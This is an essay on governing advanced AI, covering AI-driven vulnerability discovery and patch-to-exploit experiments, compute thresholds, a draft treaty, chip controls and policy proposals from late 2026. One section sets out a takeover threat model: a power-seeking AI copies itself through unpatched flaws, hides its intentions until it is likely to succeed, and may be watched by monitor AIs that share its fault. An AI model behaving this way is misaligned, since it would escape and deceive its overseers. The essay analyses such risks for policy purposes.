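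These organisations have paid security staff. Repairs fell far behind in open-source projects, which produce much of the software that the internet depends on, and some of which have only a few volunteers. In May, The Next Web counted 1,094 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that Mythos Preview had found in such projects, of which 97 had been patched. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed five months of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

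That would mean only about 4% of the flaws were fixed, but the figure is a poor estimate of the true rate. VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the published data, which cover a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic says it has found. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and may have learned of others only recently. Still, neither count is evidence that five months was enough. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but people still have to spend time checking and repairing them, so a better model can lengthen the backlog before it improves safety.

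Even the best-prepared defenders remained exposed during the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing a fix and the update reaching users. An attacker can learn from the fix what is wrong with the version that people are still using. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases they tried, from September and October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost more, and the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000.

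The same researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and never succeeded, though they warn that a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed. Two popular browsers were thus not equally exposed to the same model in the same months, which suggests that danger does not depend only on the attacker's level.

The attack on Firefox was also foreseeable. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight more from 21 Windows patches. These success rates aren't comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted patches and Epoch counted releases. Anthropic's warning came roughly four months before anyone showed that a downloadable model could do similar work. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep security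 fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship.

As of 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco takes this from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and considers it a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is decent evidence against a catastrophe within weeks of release, but weaker evidence about the following years, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that August, in which researchers at the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents.

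Defenders, including small projects that had no place in Project Glasswing, can download GLM-5.3 too. Z.ai claimed in Axios that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question.

### From hackers to AI systems that seek power

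Some of this also applies to AI systems that seek power for themselves. In Carlsmith's hard example, a system copies itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. It would get into them through the same unrepaired flaws that criminals use, so each flaw that Project Glasswing closes is one that neither can use. The backlog is also a realistic measure of how quickly society responds to a specific, well-documented warning from a company that has already done part of the work. Warnings about AI takeover will probably be vaguer and more disputed.

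The cyber case is also too encouraging for other reasons. Criminals want money or data and usually stop once they have it. People eventually notice most serious attacks, restore their systems and learn from them. An AI that wanted lasting power might do nothing suspicious until it had a good chance of success, and might use persuasion or money where hacking failed. If its attack left people permanently without control, they would have no chance to learn from it.

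Mozilla could also assume that Mythos Preview wasn't working for the attackers. Against a power-seeking AI, the defenders' best tool may be another AI built by similar methods, which may have the same fault. In that case, a lead in capability is worth much less, because *d*(*t*) in the formula above includes systems that may not be on the defenders' side.

Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI takeover. One reason is that people have long experience of criminals using new technology, but almost none of machines more capable than themselves. Another is timing. A buffer starts when the leading company has a capability and ends when less trustworthy people get it, which helps if the danger lies in those people's intentions. If the danger lies in the AI, it starts with the leading company's own system, before anyone has had time to adapt.

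If the leader's system is safe, or its staff catch the problem in time, the buffer becomes useful again. By the time a university reproduces the same kind of system two years later, the world could have better-defended computers, tested detection methods and trustworthy AI that is two years more advanced. Whether that is enough depends on how large a lead defenders need against an AI that is trying to escape, which nobody has measured for any system.

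A leading company might also discover that a system can't be controlled and decide not to deploy it. Pilz and colleagues note that falling costs would still spread the ability to build such a system, which greatly increases the chance that someone eventually does. The leading companies could agree to pause together, but Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few actors have the capability. A longer pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and they doubt that even these measures would fully control the capability's spread.

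## What would a correction that has to continue require?

If no early success can protect the world permanently, somebody has to keep finding the next capable actors and checking their systems. Governments have mostly used training compute to decide whom to check. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents. The American reporting rule of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order that established it in January 2025.

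Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, while nobody can reliably predict what the finished model can do. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, and many more people will be able to train it.

### Two ways for a threshold to fail

As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year, and a regulator that could once examine all of them can no longer keep up. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach the capability that worried lawmakers, so some models that have it never cross the threshold.

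A regulator can reduce its workload by raising the compute threshold, but it will then miss more of the dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to catch them means also dealing with many harmless ones. Based on mid-2025 counts, cutting the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have covered about ten times as many models.

In 2023 Toner and Fist summarised a series of expert workshops on how to define "frontier AI" in law. They preferred a definition that moves with the frontier to one based on a fixed level of risk, because governments most need to understand systems whose abilities are new. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would also keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, but it would stop covering a dangerous capability at about the time dozens of actors could first afford it.

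Toner and Fist also warn that strict rules give developers a reason to count compute creatively. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

### From data centres to a single server

Suppose a regulator wants a limit of 10^25 FLOP to keep covering the capability it covers today. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by *a* each year, then after *t* years the limit has to be

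10^25 ÷ *a*ᵗ

This formula doesn't include chip prices, because cheaper chips let more actors afford a training run of a given size but don't change how many operations the capability requires.

With threefold progress a year, the limit has to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years and 4.1 × 10^22 after five. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. A single server with eight of these chips would then perform 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second and reach the five-year limit in 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about five months.

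| Years from now | Limit at 3-fold progress | Chips needed for a five-month run | Limit at 1.5-fold progress | Chips needed for a five-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1,900 | 10^25 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 71 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 570 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 250 |

Later runs would be much harder for inspectors to detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. In the threefold case, the run falls below 100 chips within three years.

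The slower case is a real possibility for an actor with a single server, because small training runs seem to have gained less from algorithmic progress than large ones. If the compute needed falls 1.5-fold a year, the run still needs 250 chips after five years, and more than 13 years pass before eight are enough. That would give governments much more time to build an inspection system, though they couldn't count on steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

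These figures are for actors who train from scratch. Someone who downloads weights that already have the capability doesn't need a training run, so no threshold on new training can cover them.

### What the EU can do with its threshold

The EU can change its training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the AI Act requires the European Commission to update its criteria as technology advances. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute was below the threshold. In principle, the law can reach a small developer who trains a dangerous model on eight chips.

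In practice, somebody at the Commission first has to know that the model exists. Caputo thinks the compute threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs a simple way to decide which models to look at. Regulators have probably relied on having only a few well-known companies to watch. This approach becomes harder if many developers can build highly capable models, or if capability comes from sources other than the first stage of training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

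The Act also has geographical limits. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't apply its rules to a model that a company trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China. The rules may, however, cover companies that modify somebody else's model, so they could apply to some actors who have never trained one.

The main drawback of keeping the Act's coverage constant would be paperwork for harmless models, and small developers would have to do much of it. A threshold of 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP would apply to hundreds of existing models, most of which nobody considers dangerous. The Commission could exempt them, but it would have to examine them first.

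### A treaty that also restricts research

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. They propose this because they believe that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The upper limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, and they set it that low partly to allow for algorithmic progress.

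Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in a week but need two years for 10^24. People with unmonitored chips could therefore do small training runs freely, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

The head of the treaty's technical body could lower these limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it. This is much faster than ordinary legislation, and a falling limit probably requires this kind of mechanism.

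But Scher and colleagues don't think falling limits would be enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be smaller than a single H100 after about two and a half years. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, this would still take less than seven years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable anyway.

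Scher and colleagues propose stopping the algorithmic progress itself. Their treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It would ban funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

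Freezing algorithms with a ban on research would solve the problem in the table, since *a* would be close to 1 and the limit could stay where it was. Surveillance would then fall on researchers rather than on everyone with a computer. But the ban would be least reliable against the actors who are hardest to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

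The treaty would also come too late for some models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Since nobody can stop people from using published weights, the draft limits only the further training of existing models, to 10^23 FLOP. This is reasonable if none of these models is dangerous. If one is, governments would also have to monitor how people use AI, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive than monitoring training. They judged the models of 2025 safe enough to keep running, but the open models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

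The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record, over several years, of solving the problem of making AI safe, which could take decades. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Countries that never joined would be unable to buy AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These threats might deter a government with a large data centre, but they wouldn't help against eight chips in an office that nobody has found. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could also start a catastrophe.

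Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because the first people to build a superintelligence that obeys them, perhaps as few as one to ten, could gain unrivalled power.

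The reply is partly convincing, but it compares the treaty with only one alternative. Giving two governments a veto over the world's most important technology would also greatly concentrate power. Even if they used that power well at first, people would have to trust their successors for as long as the treaty lasted. There is also no political will for such an agreement today, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

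### Controls on chips

An actor who hasn't told anyone about a training run still needs chips, and very few companies make them. Belfield points out that many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have six to 59 manufacturers. Under Belfield's proposal, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, suggesting that large data centres could be made unable to operate above a set amount of compute without authorisation.

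Controls on the supply of chips can affect actors that no regulator has identified yet, which is a considerable advantage. But they work much better against someone who needs 1,900 chips than against someone who needs eight, because millions of chips are already in use and a small buyer can get a few from a reseller. Scharre concluded in 2024 that restrictions on compute would slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it. Strict controls could also push developers towards weaker chips or scattered groups of them, which Toner and Fist expect would be much harder to regulate.

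Chips that report their location or block forbidden computations might help with small actors, as long as their owners couldn't disable these features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist secret cheating by a capable government. Replacing or modifying the chips already in use would take longer.

Chip controls heavily burden countries outside the group that sets the rules, whose hospitals and universities also need chips. A government that can withhold computing power for safety reasons can also withhold it to win a trade dispute.

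### Conditions on releasing weights

Scharre recommended combining rules on compute with rules on models, such as export controls on certain trained models. Belfield describes a "release gate", in which independent experts test a risky model and a regulator then decides whether the company may deploy it. For open weights, this check would come at the last point when one company can still withdraw the model.

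Setting conditions on the release of model weights is also an efficient way to reach small actors. A condition on one developer can prevent thousands of people from downloading a dangerous model, and nobody has to identify them. But these conditions don't affect actors who train their own models, and they stop working for a given capability as soon as any developer outside the rules publishes equivalent weights.

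Restricting open weights would sacrifice some of what they make possible, including both safety research on the models and services that no provider can shut down. Wide distribution could also be a safety measure in itself. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* holds that the future will be safer if power is spread widely, because more people can then help to make society resilient. If a few companies or governments control all the best AI, everyone else depends on their competence and goodwill.

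This is a good argument against letting permanent controls concentrate power, but it doesn't settle whether to publish weights. A company can also give a billion people access to a model through its own service and still switch the model off if it becomes dangerous. OpenAI sells that kind of access, so it can argue for broad benefit while keeping most of the control.

### Resilience

Secure software, good disease surveillance and emergency plans work even against actors nobody has identified, and they don't require anyone to inspect computers or question researchers. Their main drawback is that each new AI capability may require new preparations.

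Scher and colleagues consider resilience worthwhile but insufficient, partly because some attacks are cheaper than the defence. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one technology too dangerous to defend against. Nobody can test that claim in advance, but it applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. Resilience could still provide much of the protection needed against actors who reach an older and weaker capability.

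### The proposals of late 2026

In November and early December 2026, several companies, legislators and governments proposed ways to control advanced AI. The proposals differ in whom they would bind, for how long, and what would happen if someone outside the arrangement developed equally advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who would be bound? | For how long? | What if an outsider reaches the same level? |
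|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers that agree to them | Until safety methods reach a milestone, then up to the next limit | The outsider can continue |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Developers subject to US law | While the law is in force | The regulator has little power abroad |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by promise | No deadlines | No common limit to enforce |
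| UN secretary-general's call | Possibly all countries, but none yet | Countries have a year to develop the framework | Still to be negotiated |

OpenAI's proposal is the most technical. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for limits of this kind on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

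Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP because it measures the result of the first training stage. A developer with a more efficient algorithm can't get a better text predictor past the limit just by using less compute. But developers can still make the model more capable afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage.

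Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and a fixed limit would slowly lose coverage, as a compute threshold does. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly once companies had no other way to improve their models.

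Developers could also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. Larsen et al. still think a limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing down.

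A limit of this kind holds back only the actors who have reached it, so later actors can keep catching up. If the leading companies stopped at a limit for a year, models with similar abilities might well be available to download before the year was over, because open-weight models have recently been between two and ten months behind. Defenders would have gained a year to prepare, but the leading companies would have lost most of the lead that lets them defend everyone else. It would help if the developers of open models agreed to a lower limit for published weights, but they would have to accept being permanently behind.

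American legislators could make limits compulsory. On 4 December, the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and this requirement could cover open-weight models from American developers such as Amazon.

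The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most to keep correction going. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Liability is useful because it can apply to a developer that no inspector has visited, though a small group may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall about fivefold in that time.

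None of the three would give an American regulator authority over a Chinese company that publishes weights in China. The regulator might be able to stop American businesses from using the model, but it couldn't remove copies from computers elsewhere.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November, is international but commits its signatories to less. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be valuable, because a fault in one company's system may also exist in models that others have built by similar methods. But the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

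Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework could cover every country, as continuing correction requires. The countries would still have to agree on the limits, on who inspects whom, and on what to do about a government that refuses.

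How much time an agreement gains could depend on which actors it covers. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they expected the next closest actor to catch up within a couple of years.
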